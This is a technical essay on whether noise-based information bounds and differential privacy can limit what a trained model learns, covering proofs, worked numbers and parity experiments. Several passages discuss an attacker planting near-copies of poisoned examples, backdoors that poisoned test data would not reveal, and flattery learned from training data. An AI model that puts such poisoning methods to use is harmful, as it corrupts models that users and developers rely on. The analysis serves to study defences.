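Smaller batches have more sampling noise, but they probably wouldn't help stop a model learning. Barzilai and Shamir proved their results for batches of one example, and they expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps needed to learn but not the number of examples. Chen and colleagues get a similar number of examples from a rough calculation for one large batch. If so, the model would learn about as much from the same data at any batch size.

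It is also hard to keep a model from seeing an example twice. Dandi and colleagues note that real datasets contain many similar examples, and they expect even single-pass training on such data to behave as if it reused batches. An attacker could make this more likely by inserting several near-copies of each poisoned example.

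## Proofs that limit the total information in the weights

Gaussian noise added at every step limits how much a trained model can depend on its particular training data, whether the target function is easy or hard. The proofs treat each update as a message sent from the data to the weights over a noisy channel. Information theory limits how much one such message can convey, and adding up these limits over all the steps gives an upper bound for the whole run.

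Most of these proofs concern stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGD with added Gaussian noise). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) traces the approach to *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018). Most later work refines the bound in that 2018 paper.

### Each step as a noisy message

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. The result of a fair coin toss, for example, carries 1 bit of information, or about 0.69 nats. I(S; W) is the mutual information between the training data S and the final weights W.

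Suppose that the gradient used at each step has length at most L, the learning rate is η, and the noise on each of the d weights has standard deviation σ. The derivation has four steps:

1. The final weights depend on the data only through the path that training took, so they can't reveal more than the whole path does.
2. The information in the path is the sum of what each new position adds to the positions before it.
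3. Given the current weights, the next position reveals only an update of length at most ηL, blurred by noise. For a given average squared length, a Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution, which limits what the step can add to (d/2) · ln(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) nats.
4. Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, this is at most η²L²/(2σ²), and the number of weights drops out.

The total is therefore

I(S; W) ≤ Σ η²L²/(2σ²)

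where the sum is over the training steps. The loss can have any shape, and batches can have any size, because L limits the batch average. The choice of examples must not depend on the current weights.

Pensia and colleagues point out that the argument fails for plain SGD. If the weights are exact real numbers and training adds no noise, the digits of a single weight could encode the entire dataset, and the mutual information can be infinite.

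### A budget of 721 bits

If ηL/σ = 0.1, the noise on each weight is ten times the length of the longest possible update. One step then conveys at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, and 100,000 steps convey at most 500 nats, or about 721 bits. For comparison, 100 million weights stored at 16 bits each can hold 1.6 billion bits.

A 128-bit encryption key would take up less than a fifth of this budget. Suppose the key occurs in every batch, and the gradient always has its maximum length and pushes 128 weights equally hard. It pushes a weight up for each 1 in the key and down for each 0. After 100,000 steps, the push has moved each of these weights about 2.8 times as far as the accumulated noise typically has. The sign of a weight then gives the right bit 99.7% of the time, and all 128 are right about 72% of the time.

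A limit on the total information in the weights doesn't determine which information is left out. Despite the noise, the model still learns from strong gradients that keep pointing the same way, whether they come from the rules of grammar or from a key that somebody copied into every batch.

Some unwanted learning uses very little of the information that these proofs allow. I(S; W) measures how much the weights depend on which examples are in the training set. If 5% of all conversations reward flattery, any large training set teaches flattery, so learning to flatter adds almost nothing to I(S; W). If the target function is itself a random secret, the same derivation limits how much information the weights contain about it, but a parity on 100 bits takes only 100 bits to specify, so a limit of 100 bits or more doesn't rule out learning it.

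### From information to test error

The researchers who developed these bounds mainly wanted to explain generalisation, which means doing as well on new data as on the training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for n independent examples and losses between 0 and 1,

|average test loss − average training loss| ≤ √(I(S; W)/(2n))

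with the information in nats. The averages are over possible training sets and over the randomness of training. With 500 nats and a million examples, the gap is at most √(500/2,000,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

This limit applies to an average, and a single run can exceed it. Another of Xu and Raginsky's theorems gives a limit of about 14 points that holds with 95% probability.

A small gap between training and test performance is not evidence that a model has learned nothing unwanted. If the test data come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a backdoor works equally well on both and doesn't widen the gap.

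### What enough noise costs

Noise ten times the longest update, on every weight, does a lot of damage. For convex losses, which have no false minima, Pensia and colleagues show that the average of the weights over T steps has a training loss within

G²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + dσ²/(2η)

of the minimum, where G is the largest possible distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The last term is the cost of the noise, and it grows with the number of weights.

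If G and L are both 1 and the learning rate is the best possible, this is about √(d/(2I)), ignoring the small middle term, where I is the information budget in nats. A budget of 500 nats therefore guarantees a training loss within 0.1 of the minimum only for models with up to ten weights. For 100 million weights, the same guarantee needs 5 billion nats.

The table shows how the limits change with the noise, for 100,000 steps and a million examples.

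| Noise on each weight, relative to the longest update | Information limit | Limit on the average gap | Most weights with the 0.1 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 7 bits | 0.16 points | None |
| 10 times | 721 bits | 1.6 points | 10 |
| Equal | 72,000 bits | 16 points | 1,000 |
| One tenth | 7.2 million bits | No limit | 100,000 |

The last column shows only what the formula guarantees, and actual training may do better. But the conflict is real, and researchers who use Langevin dynamics usually choose much weaker noise. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives the typical standard deviation as √(2η/β), where β is often proportional to the number of examples. If β is a million, the learning rate η is 0.01 and L is 1, the noise is about 0.00014 per weight. A single step can then convey 2,500 nats, which makes the bound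 on the gap useless.

### Tighter counts

The original bound treats every gradient as if it had the maximum length, L, and were completely unpredictable. For deep networks without gradient clipping, L can be very large or even infinite. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) instead uses part of the training data to predict each gradient and counts only the prediction error. In the tightest version, the prediction uses all but one of the training examples. Most small batches don't contain the missing example, so the prediction is exact and those steps add nothing to the bound.

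In experiments on several image datasets and architectures, Negrea and colleagues found that the squared forecast errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths. They warn, however, that the noise levels and learning rates that give the tightest bounds also make it difficult to reach a very low training error.

Forecasting makes the bound a better guide to the gap but less useful for judging unwanted behaviour. If many conversations reward flattery, the part of the gradient that teaches it can be predicted from the other examples, so the refined count leaves it out.

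Bu and colleagues' bound uses the information in the weights about each individual example instead of the whole dataset. It is never looser than the original bound, and for Langevin dynamics it counts only the steps that use the example. Under one common learning-rate schedule, this tightens the bound by a factor of √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, the factor is about 3.7.

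*Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) extends the idea to mini-batches. In the running example, batches of ten would use each of the million examples once in 100,000 steps. If every single-example gradient has length at most L, the final weights contain at most 0.0001 nats of information about any one example, and the limit on the gap falls from 1.6 to 0.7 points.

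That figure is an average over everything the example might have contained. If only one record in a million holds a 128-bit key, a model could store the key in full and add only about 0.00009 nats to the average. Ruling this out requires a guarantee for every possible record, which differential privacy provides. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) also moves away from averages by using maximal leakage, which measures how much the weights could improve anyone's best guess about any property of the data. A limit on maximal leakage gives bounds on the gap that hold with high probability.

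Wang and colleagues also prove that later noise erases information about examples used early on, if training keeps the weights within a bounded region and uses each example once. If the region is 4σ across before each addition of noise, every later step removes about 5% of the remaining information, and 100 steps leave less than 1%. But if the region is 20σ across, the guaranteed loss is negligible for more than 10²² steps. In a model with a million weights, the noise vector added in one step is about 1,000σ long, so a region small enough to make the guarantee useful would let the model learn almost nothing.

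They concede that their bounds may be too large to be useful as numbers, but the bounds do track the true gap. They are lower for networks trained on correct labels than on corrupted ones, and they fall as networks get wider, whereas many older complexity measures rise.

### Imaginary noise

Developers mostly train without added noise, and the original bound then gives no limit. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by adding noise "only during the analysis". SGD runs as usual, and the proof tracks an imaginary copy of the weights that receives the same updates plus Gaussian noise. The gradients are computed at the real weights, so the copy never influences training. At the end, the copy equals the real weights plus the accumulated noise.

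Their bound on the gap has two parts. The first limits the information in the copy, and grows with the variance of the gradients and with how much the population gradient changes when noise shifts the weights. The second accounts for the difference between the copy and the real model, and depends on how differently the noise would change the training loss and the test loss. More imaginary noise reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. At the best noise level, the bound is small when the model sits in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss.

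The imaginary noise removes no information from the real weights. Suppose a model stores a 128-bit key in the sixth decimal place of 128 weights. Imaginary noise of 0.001 makes the key unreadable in the noisy copy, and the bound on the gap can be small if the loss is flat. But anyone with the real weights can still read the key. To hide it, a developer would have to release the noisy copy instead and accept the change in its loss.

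Neu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is far from tight. For small batches and one pass through n examples, it gives a gap of order n^(−1/3), and only if the learning rate is of order 1/n. Other methods give n^(−1/2) for convex losses with much higher learning rates. For a million examples, ignoring constants, these gaps are 0.01 and 0.001. The bound also improves with batch size, although larger batches often generalise worse in practice. The schedule of imaginary noise has to be fixed before training.

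Two papers from 2026 relax this last restriction. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets the imaginary noise at each step depend on the earlier weights, batches and gradients. The noise could, for instance, be stronger in directions where past gradients varied more. Because the noise pattern then depends on the data, the bound generally includes an extra penalty term.

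Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, let the imaginary changes to the weights depend on everything in the run, including the training data and the final weights, so the proof can use the best changes for each trained model instead of one compromise for all possible models. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, their bound was only a few percentage points above the true gap. It also followed the true gap as the batch size changed, whereas an earlier bound of this type rose when smaller batches reduced the true gap.

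### Easy problems with loose bounds

Even for simple convex problems, a model can generalise well while its weights hold a lot of information about the data. One example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian variable by averaging n samples, with squared error as the loss. The average is an exact function of the data, so the total information is infinite and the original bound is useless. Bu and colleagues calculate that each sample contributes only ½ · ln(n/(n − 1)) nats, or 0.0005 for 1,000 samples. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.045 times the variance, while the true gap is 0.002 times.

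*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) proves that no algorithm with the best possible error rate avoids the problem. The examples are points in d dimensions, and the loss is the squared distance from the weights to a point, so the best weights are again the mean. Standard arguments limit the gap to the order of 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Yet for any such algorithm, there is a data distribution for which the weights carry at least about d/n^3.5 bits about the data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

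Livni argues that adding noise doesn't help because it either ruins the training or is "too small to delete enough information". The upper bound for Langevin dynamics doesn't contain the dimension d, but it is consistent with this argument because keeping the bound low in high dimensions requires noise that makes the training error large, as the table above shows.

However, the theorem matters only for very large models. By its formula, the information bound becomes worse than the standard one when the number of weights, d, exceeds about n^3.5, where n is the number of examples. This threshold is 10 million weights for 100 examples and 10²¹ weights for a million examples.

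Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, studied gradient descent on a broader class of convex problems, where a suitable learning rate and number of steps give an error of order 1/√n. They proved that bounds based on I(S; W) can't establish this rate. Neither can a variant that pairs each training example with an unused one and measures how much the weights reveal about which of the two was used. That quantity is always finite, at most one bit per example, but it can still be too large. Adding hypothetical Gaussian noise to the final weights in the proof doesn't establish the rate either, even if the noise is tuned to the data distribution.

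Peng and colleagues do reach the 1/√n rate for these problems, because their imaginary changes can depend on the training data. They conclude that accurate learners may memorise a lot but lie close to other learners that memorise little. Those other learners appear only in the proof, and the weights that gradient descent produces still contain whatever was memorised.

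## Proofs about single records: differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits the effect of every possible record, not just the average one. Its definition compares the outcomes of training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

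The probabilities come from the randomness in training, including any added noise. S could be the set of all models that complete a certain patient's phone number correctly. With ε = 0.1, including the patient's record makes such a model at most 1.11 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the outcome can't depend on the data at all.

The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition and expose δn of n records on average. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n. With Gaussian noise, the same training run also satisfies the guarantee for any smaller δ, with some larger ε, so it doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

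A "record" can mean one training example or everything that one person contributed. Definitions also differ on whether D′ lacks the record or replaces it with another. For the same ε, the replacement version is roughly twice as strong, so values of ε are comparable only if both choices match.

The guarantee still holds after any later use of the weights that doesn't involve the training data again. If several private procedures use the same data, the ε and δ for all of them together are at most the sums of their individual values.

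### DP-SGD step by step

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary SGD in two places. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability B/N, so that the batch has about B examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each chosen example separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a cap C to length C, keeping its direction.
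4. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B and take an ordinary gradient step.

The cap is necessary because a neural network's gradient can otherwise be arbitrarily long. If one record had a gradient of length 1,000, noise of 1 on the sum wouldn't hide it. With a cap of 1, adding or removing any record moves the sum by at most 1.

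Ordinary training often caps gradients too, but it caps the batch average, which doesn't protect single records. One record with a gradient of length one million would dominate a batch of 1,000 typical examples, so the capped average would point almost exactly in that record's direction.

Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because an attacker doesn't know which batches included a given record. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* points out that many implementations instead shuffle the data and go through it in order. The standard calculation of ε doesn't apply to them. For a fixed guarantee, the noise added at each step has to grow with the square root of the total number of steps.

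The standard analysis covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, so the same limit applies whether an attacker sees every update or only the final weights.

### A secret of nine random digits

Suppose one record contains nine random digits that occur nowhere else. A model trained without that record contains no information about the digits, so anyone who uses it to guess them succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so after training on the record the probability is at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ + δ.

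In practice δ may be the larger part. For a million records and δ = 10⁻⁷, the limit is about one in nine million.

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it limits only how much training on the record adds to that knowledge. Someone who already has eight of the digits can guess the ninth with probability 0.1. With ε = 2, the upper bound on that probability after training is 0.74 plus δ, which is little protection.

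Copies of the secret weaken the guarantee quickly. If k records contain it, removing each one multiplies the limit by e^ε. Ponomareva and colleagues state that (ε, δ)-privacy for one record implies (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-privacy for a group of k. The table shows the resulting limits on the chance of recovering the nine digits, leaving out the δ term.

| Records containing the secret | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 10 |
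|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00002 | No useful limit |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.49 | No useful limit |

With ten records and ε = 2, the factor is e²⁰, or about 490 million, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. The δ term weakens it further, growing to about 5 × 10⁹ · δ, which is far above 1 when δ is 10⁻⁷. The last column matters because deep learning often uses values of ε up to 10.

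These are upper limits, and a model may reveal much less. A developer can restore the original guarantee by training with a tenth of the ε, or avoid the problem by removing duplicates. Treating everything from one person as a single record helps if one person wrote all ten documents, but not if ten different people did. The same arithmetic limits the effect of one planted record, and the limit weakens just as fast when an attacker plants more.

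### Why common patterns survive

A rough calculation shows how common a pattern must be to stand out from the noise. With a cap of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and batches of 10,000, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 1 in any fixed direction, so the noise on the batch average has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. Averaging over 10,000 steps divides this by 100, to 10⁻⁶.

If a share f of all records push the weights in that direction, each with a gradient of length 1, they contribute f to the average gradient at every step. A pattern in more than about one record per million can therefore have a detectable effect on the weights despite the noise.

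This is a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes the gradients keep the same direction and stay at full length, but real gradients change as the weights move, and they shrink once the model fits the pattern. It also ignores noise in other directions and the variation among records without the pattern.

Still, the contribution from a widespread behaviour is far larger than the noise. If 5% of conversations reward flattery, as in the earlier example, their contribution is 50,000 times the averaged noise.

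How well these settings protect one record depends on the size of the dataset. The run processes 100 million examples in total, counting repeats. If the dataset has 100 million records, each occurs about once and contributes at most 1 to the sum over the run, while the accumulated noise is 100. If it has a million records, each occurs about 100 times and can contribute up to about 100, as much as the noise.

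The noise also affects every weight. In a network with 100 million weights, the noise added in one step to the average of 10,000 capped gradients has a total length of about 1, which is the maximum length of that average. For convex losses, Ponomareva and colleagues report that variants of DP-SGD can get within about √p/(εn) of the lowest possible training loss, where p is the number of weights and n the number of records. With 100 million weights and ε = 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gap is 0.005 for a million records and 0.00005 for 100 million. For non-convex losses, which include those of most neural networks, no such guarantee exists and DP-SGD may diverge.

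### Private learning of parities

Differential privacy limits only the effect of single records, so it needn't stop a learner from finding a hard function that every record supports. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) proved that a private learner exists for every finite family of functions. It picks a function at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε · mistakes/2), where "mistakes" is the number of errors the function makes on the training data. Changing one record changes that number by at most 1, which makes the choice private. Yet with ε = 1, a function that makes 100 fewer mistakes than another is e⁵⁰ times as likely to be chosen.

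For correctly labelled data, this requires on the order of ln|H|/(εα) examples, where |H| is the number of functions in the family and α is the permitted error rate. For parities on 100 bits, ln|H| is only about 69, but the learner has to score all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, which is impossible in practice.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also found an efficient private method for parities, which relies on Gaussian elimination instead of gradients:

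1. With probability ½, report failure and stop.
2. Otherwise, select each example independently with probability ε/4.
3. Solve the selected equations by Gaussian elimination.
4. Output one of the solutions at random, or report failure if there are none.

To see why this is private, suppose the other selected examples leave eight possible subsets, each with probability 1/8. If the record's equation agrees with the others, adding it either changes nothing or eliminates four subsets, which raises the probability of each remaining one to 1/4. Selecting the record therefore at most doubles the probability of any subset. Because the method selects the record with probability only ε/4, the overall increase is at most a factor of e^ε. An eliminated subset also keeps most of its probability, since the record usually isn't selected.

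A record with a wrong label can contradict the others and leave no solution. Without the first step, one such record could make failure possible where it had been impossible, and a failed run would reveal that the record was there. The first step keeps the probability of failure at ½ or more, so one record changes it by only a small factor.

For a 100-bit parity with ε = 0.5, about 2,800 random examples give the method at least a one-in-four chance of success. That figure allows an error of up to 40%, which is strict enough to identify the correct parity because every other parity is wrong on half of all inputs. Seventeen runs on separate data have a 99% chance of including at least one success, and the learner can find it by adding noise to each run's test error and comparing the results.

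Private learning therefore differs from learning with wrong labels, although both seem to require that small changes in the data don't matter much. No efficient method is known for learning parities from data with wrong labels. The private method needs correct labels to find the parity, but it protects the records even if the labels are wrong.

An efficient learner needs more examples than one with unlimited computing time. Its number of examples grows with the number of bits multiplied by log(1/β), where β is the permitted chance of failure, while the unlimited learner needs only the sum of the two. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) proves that no polynomial-time learner with δ = 0 can match the unlimited learner unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

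### When people randomise their own data

The private parity method works on the true records and needs somebody trustworthy to hold them. In local differential privacy, each person randomises their own data before sending it. In a classic survey technique, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 20%, but no single answer proves what is true of the person who gave it.

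Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that learners in this local setting can learn the same families as statistical query learners, up to polynomial factors. One direction is simple, because a local learner can estimate the average of a query by having each person compute its value on their own record, add noise, and send the result. For a query with values between −1 and 1, an average over roughly 1/(ε²τ²) people is accurate to within the tolerance τ.

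In the other direction, a query learner can imitate the randomised messages without seeing any records. It generates a message from a dummy record, then uses a statistical query to estimate how often a random person would send it. If the message is more likely to come from the dummy record than from a random person, the learner tends to discard it and try again. Local privacy ensures that no message is more than e^ε times as likely from one record as from another, so about e^ε attempts are enough on average.

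The limits on query learners therefore also apply to local learners. No local learner can learn parities on n bits from a polynomial number of people, even with unlimited computing time. This includes gradient training in which each person computes a gradient on their own data and adds enough Laplace noise (a common alternative to Gaussian noise) to satisfy local privacy before sending it. Random noise is enough to hide long parities here, without an adversary choosing it, because each person adds it before the gradients are averaged.

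This adds much more noise. If 10,000 people each add noise of standard deviation 1, the noise in their average has standard deviation 0.01. If a trusted server instead adds the same noise once to the sum, the figure is 0.0001. Over the 100 million examples in the earlier heuristic, the noise averages out to 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. The signal from flattery in 5% of the records would still be 500 times as strong as the noise.

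Some functions are easy for local learners only if later queries can depend on earlier answers. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a family of such functions, each defined by a hidden subset of the input bits. On half of the inputs, the function reveals whether one particular bit is in the subset. On the other half, it gives the parity of the bits in the subset, possibly reversed. A learner can find the subset with one round of queries and test for the reversal with one more. A learner that must choose all its queries in advance needs exponentially many to get the error reliably below a quarter. Gradient training can adapt its queries, since each gradient depends on the current weights.

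### Cut-offs and the Littlestone dimension

Some very simple functions are harder to learn privately than parities. A threshold function gives 1 for every number at or above some cut-off and 0 below it. Without privacy, the number of examples needed to learn the cut-off to a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many possible positions there are. Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that a private learner needs more examples as the number of positions grows, and can't learn thresholds at all if there are infinitely many.

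If the inputs were known to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, a private learner could choose from a fixed list of cut-offs, such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. But a PAC learner must work for every distribution, including one that packs almost all the data between two entries on the list. The learner must then use the positions of the examples to place the cut-off correctly, and privacy restricts how it can use them.

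The first step of the proof is to find a large set of positions on which the learner's prediction at a point depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below that point. The predictions go from mostly 0 to mostly 1, so they must jump noticeably at some example. Moving that example across a wide gap moves the jump with it. The resulting outcomes each mark a different position, but privacy requires them to be nearly indistinguishable. With m examples, both can hold for at most about 2^(m²) positions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

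The set in the first step may be far smaller than the full range, so the lower bound on m grows extremely slowly, on the order of log*(N). Here N is the number of positions, and log* counts how many times one must take the logarithm to reach 1. For 65,536 positions, log* is 4, and for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ positions it is 5. The bound is tiny for any number of positions that a computer can store.

Thresholds lead to a general test of which families of functions are privately learnable. The Littlestone dimension of a family is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. Some function in the family must fit all the declared labels. For thresholds with 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can force ten mistakes by always naming the middle of the remaining range.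 If there are infinitely many possible cut-offs, the opponent can force any number of mistakes.

A theorem from mathematical logic, due to Saharon Shelah, implies that every family with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of functions that behave like thresholds. Alon and colleagues used it to show that no such family is privately learnable. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) proved the converse, that every family with finite Littlestone dimension is privately learnable. The equivalence holds for approximate privacy, where δ is positive but very small.

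This measure of difficulty is very different from how hard functions are to learn from gradients. Parities on 100 bits and cut-offs among 2¹⁰⁰ positions both form families of 2¹⁰⁰ functions with a Littlestone dimension of 100. At a tolerance of 0.001, no feasible number of statistical queries can find the parity, but a binary search finds a nearly correct cut-off with about 200 queries.

### How many examples privacy costs

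The first general method for private learning needed a number of examples doubly exponential in the Littlestone dimension d. Later work reduced this to about d⁶, and *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) reduced it to about d⁵. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026) proved that on the order of d log d examples are enough. For d = 100, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, this lowers the number of examples from ten billion to a few hundred. The result doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

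Several researchers had conjectured that families that are easy to learn without privacy could be learned privately from far fewer examples, with the number depending on d only through log*(d). A month later, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. They constructed families that can be learned from a constant number of examples without privacy but require on the order of d log d examples with it. Moran and Yan's bound is therefore the best possible for such families, up to a constant factor.

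The proof uses the same group calculation as the nine-digit secret. Each family contains a hidden chain of m = d − 2 nested sets, and each training example comes from one link of the chain. If all the examples from one link were missing, about m⁴ equally likely candidates for that link would remain. With n examples, each link has about n/m. At ε = 1, a link's examples can multiply the chance of finding the right candidate by only about e^(n/m), ignoring constants in the exponent. This factor must be polynomially large in m for learning to succeed, so n must be at least of order m log m.

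In principle, a private learner can learn any function that a real network can represent. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(1.6 billion) functions, and every finite family of functions is privately learnable. For ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the generic method of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues would need around 10¹¹ correctly labelled examples and an impossible amount of computation. But these theorems concern the best private learner, and DP-SGD can fail on functions that other private methods learn.

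### Tasks that require memorisation

Privacy reduces accuracy more directly when the data contain many small groups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines how much a model memorises an example's label as the probability that the model predicts the label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training without that example. The average of this difference is almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. If a model gets 100% of its training examples right but only 75% of new ones, the average memorisation is about 0.25.

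Feldman's argument concerns groups that occur only once in a training set of n examples, such as one species of bird photographed from an unusual angle. Learning the label of that one example lowers the test error by about 1/n if the group makes up about 1/n of all data, but by almost nothing if the group is far rarer. With only one example, the learner can't tell which kind of group it has seen. When groups with a frequency near 1/n are common, as they are in long-tailed data, a learner therefore has to memorise the labels of both kinds of group to get close to the lowest possible error.

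In one case, there are 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't memorise these labels has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of around 15%.

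The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a group has only one example, the learner cannot tell that its label is wrong, and fitting the label is still the best choice as long as labels are usually right. In a group with many examples, the learner can detect the mistake by comparing the label with the others.

Differential privacy limits this memorisation. Suppose there are ten classes, and a model trained without the example gives the right label with probability 0.1. Training on the example can raise that probability to at most 0.27 for ε = 1 and 0.74 for ε = 2, plus δ. Strong privacy therefore prevents most memorisation of such labels, but the weaker guarantees common in deep learning allow a great deal. The loss of accuracy falls mainly on rare groups, such as patients with uncommon conditions.

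Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that some tasks require memorizing far more than labels, which carry only about three bits each when there are ten possible values. For variants of next-symbol prediction and of assigning labels to clusters, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. A learner that has seen only one example from a group can't tell which details the whole group shares, so it has to keep them all. The result doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the type of model.

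On such tasks, noise strong enough to hide every record must also reduce accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets. Feldman's theorem also assumes that the other examples don't reveal a rare group's label. A model that can predict the label from related groups doesn't need to memorise it.

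Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation. For convex problems, they take any learner that memorises, project its weights onto a random low-dimensional space, and round them. The resulting learner doesn't memorise, and its gap between training and test loss is comparable to the original's. This result is compatible with those of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues, which concern the test error itself, because a model that ignores its training data has no gap on average but may still be wrong most of the time.

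## Experiments with artificial hard functions

Researchers train networks on artificial functions because they know the right answer for every input and can make the function as hard as they like. They can also use training runs to answer questions the proofs leave open, such as how long a parity must be before an ordinary network fails to learn it, and what has to change for the network to succeed.

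### Long parities and ordinary networks

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to predict the parity of a random subset of d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d neurons, more than enough to represent any parity on d bits. The neurons used the ReLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The networks were trained with the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output is on the correct side by a fixed margin. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d rose, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

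Rounding probably didn't cause this failure. The bound in the same paper implies that the population gradient for one 30-bit parity typically differs from the average over all such parities by at most 1/32,768 of the length of a single-example gradient. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can register differences of that size. Sampling noise is a much bigger obstacle, because averaging it down to the size of the difference takes about a billion examples, and the difference changes whenever the weights move.

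### Short parities and hidden progress

Networks can learn short parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 network designs, from a single neuron with a wave-shaped activation function to two-layer networks of 1,000 neurons, with batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. They also varied the loss function and the distribution of the starting weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. A simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more and the Adam optimiser.

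In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then jumped to 100%. Two results suggest that SGD did not find the right subset by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Training also took about the same time when Barak and colleagues repeated it from the same starting weights with different examples.

The network makes progress during the plateau because the gradient is larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones from the start. Take one ReLU neuron with 31 input bits (each +1 or −1), all its weights equal to 1, and a four-bit parity as the target. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, so each gradient value is a correlation between a majority vote and some parity. For a relevant weight, that parity is over the other three relevant bits, and the gradient's size is about 0.0025. For an irrelevant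 weight, it is over five bits, and the size is about 0.0003. The relevant weights therefore move faster long before accuracy changes. Barak and colleagues measured gaps of a similar order in ordinary networks, and saw the largest change in any weight grow steadily while the accuracy curve was flat. A developer who watches only loss and accuracy could miss this learning until it is nearly complete.

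Here, the gradient for each weight on a single example is −1, 0 or 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, nearly 300 times the signal for a relevant weight. Averaging this sampling noise down to the size of the gap takes about 100,000 examples. Yet SGD learned parities of four bits out of 30 even with a batch size of one.

Barak and colleagues report that their proofs and experimental results also hold when some labels are randomly flipped. If 10% of labels are wrong, every correlation with the label shrinks to 80% of its size, so finding it takes about 1.6 times as many examples. Wrong labels impair Gaussian elimination far more than this.

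### Later results on sparse and noisy parities

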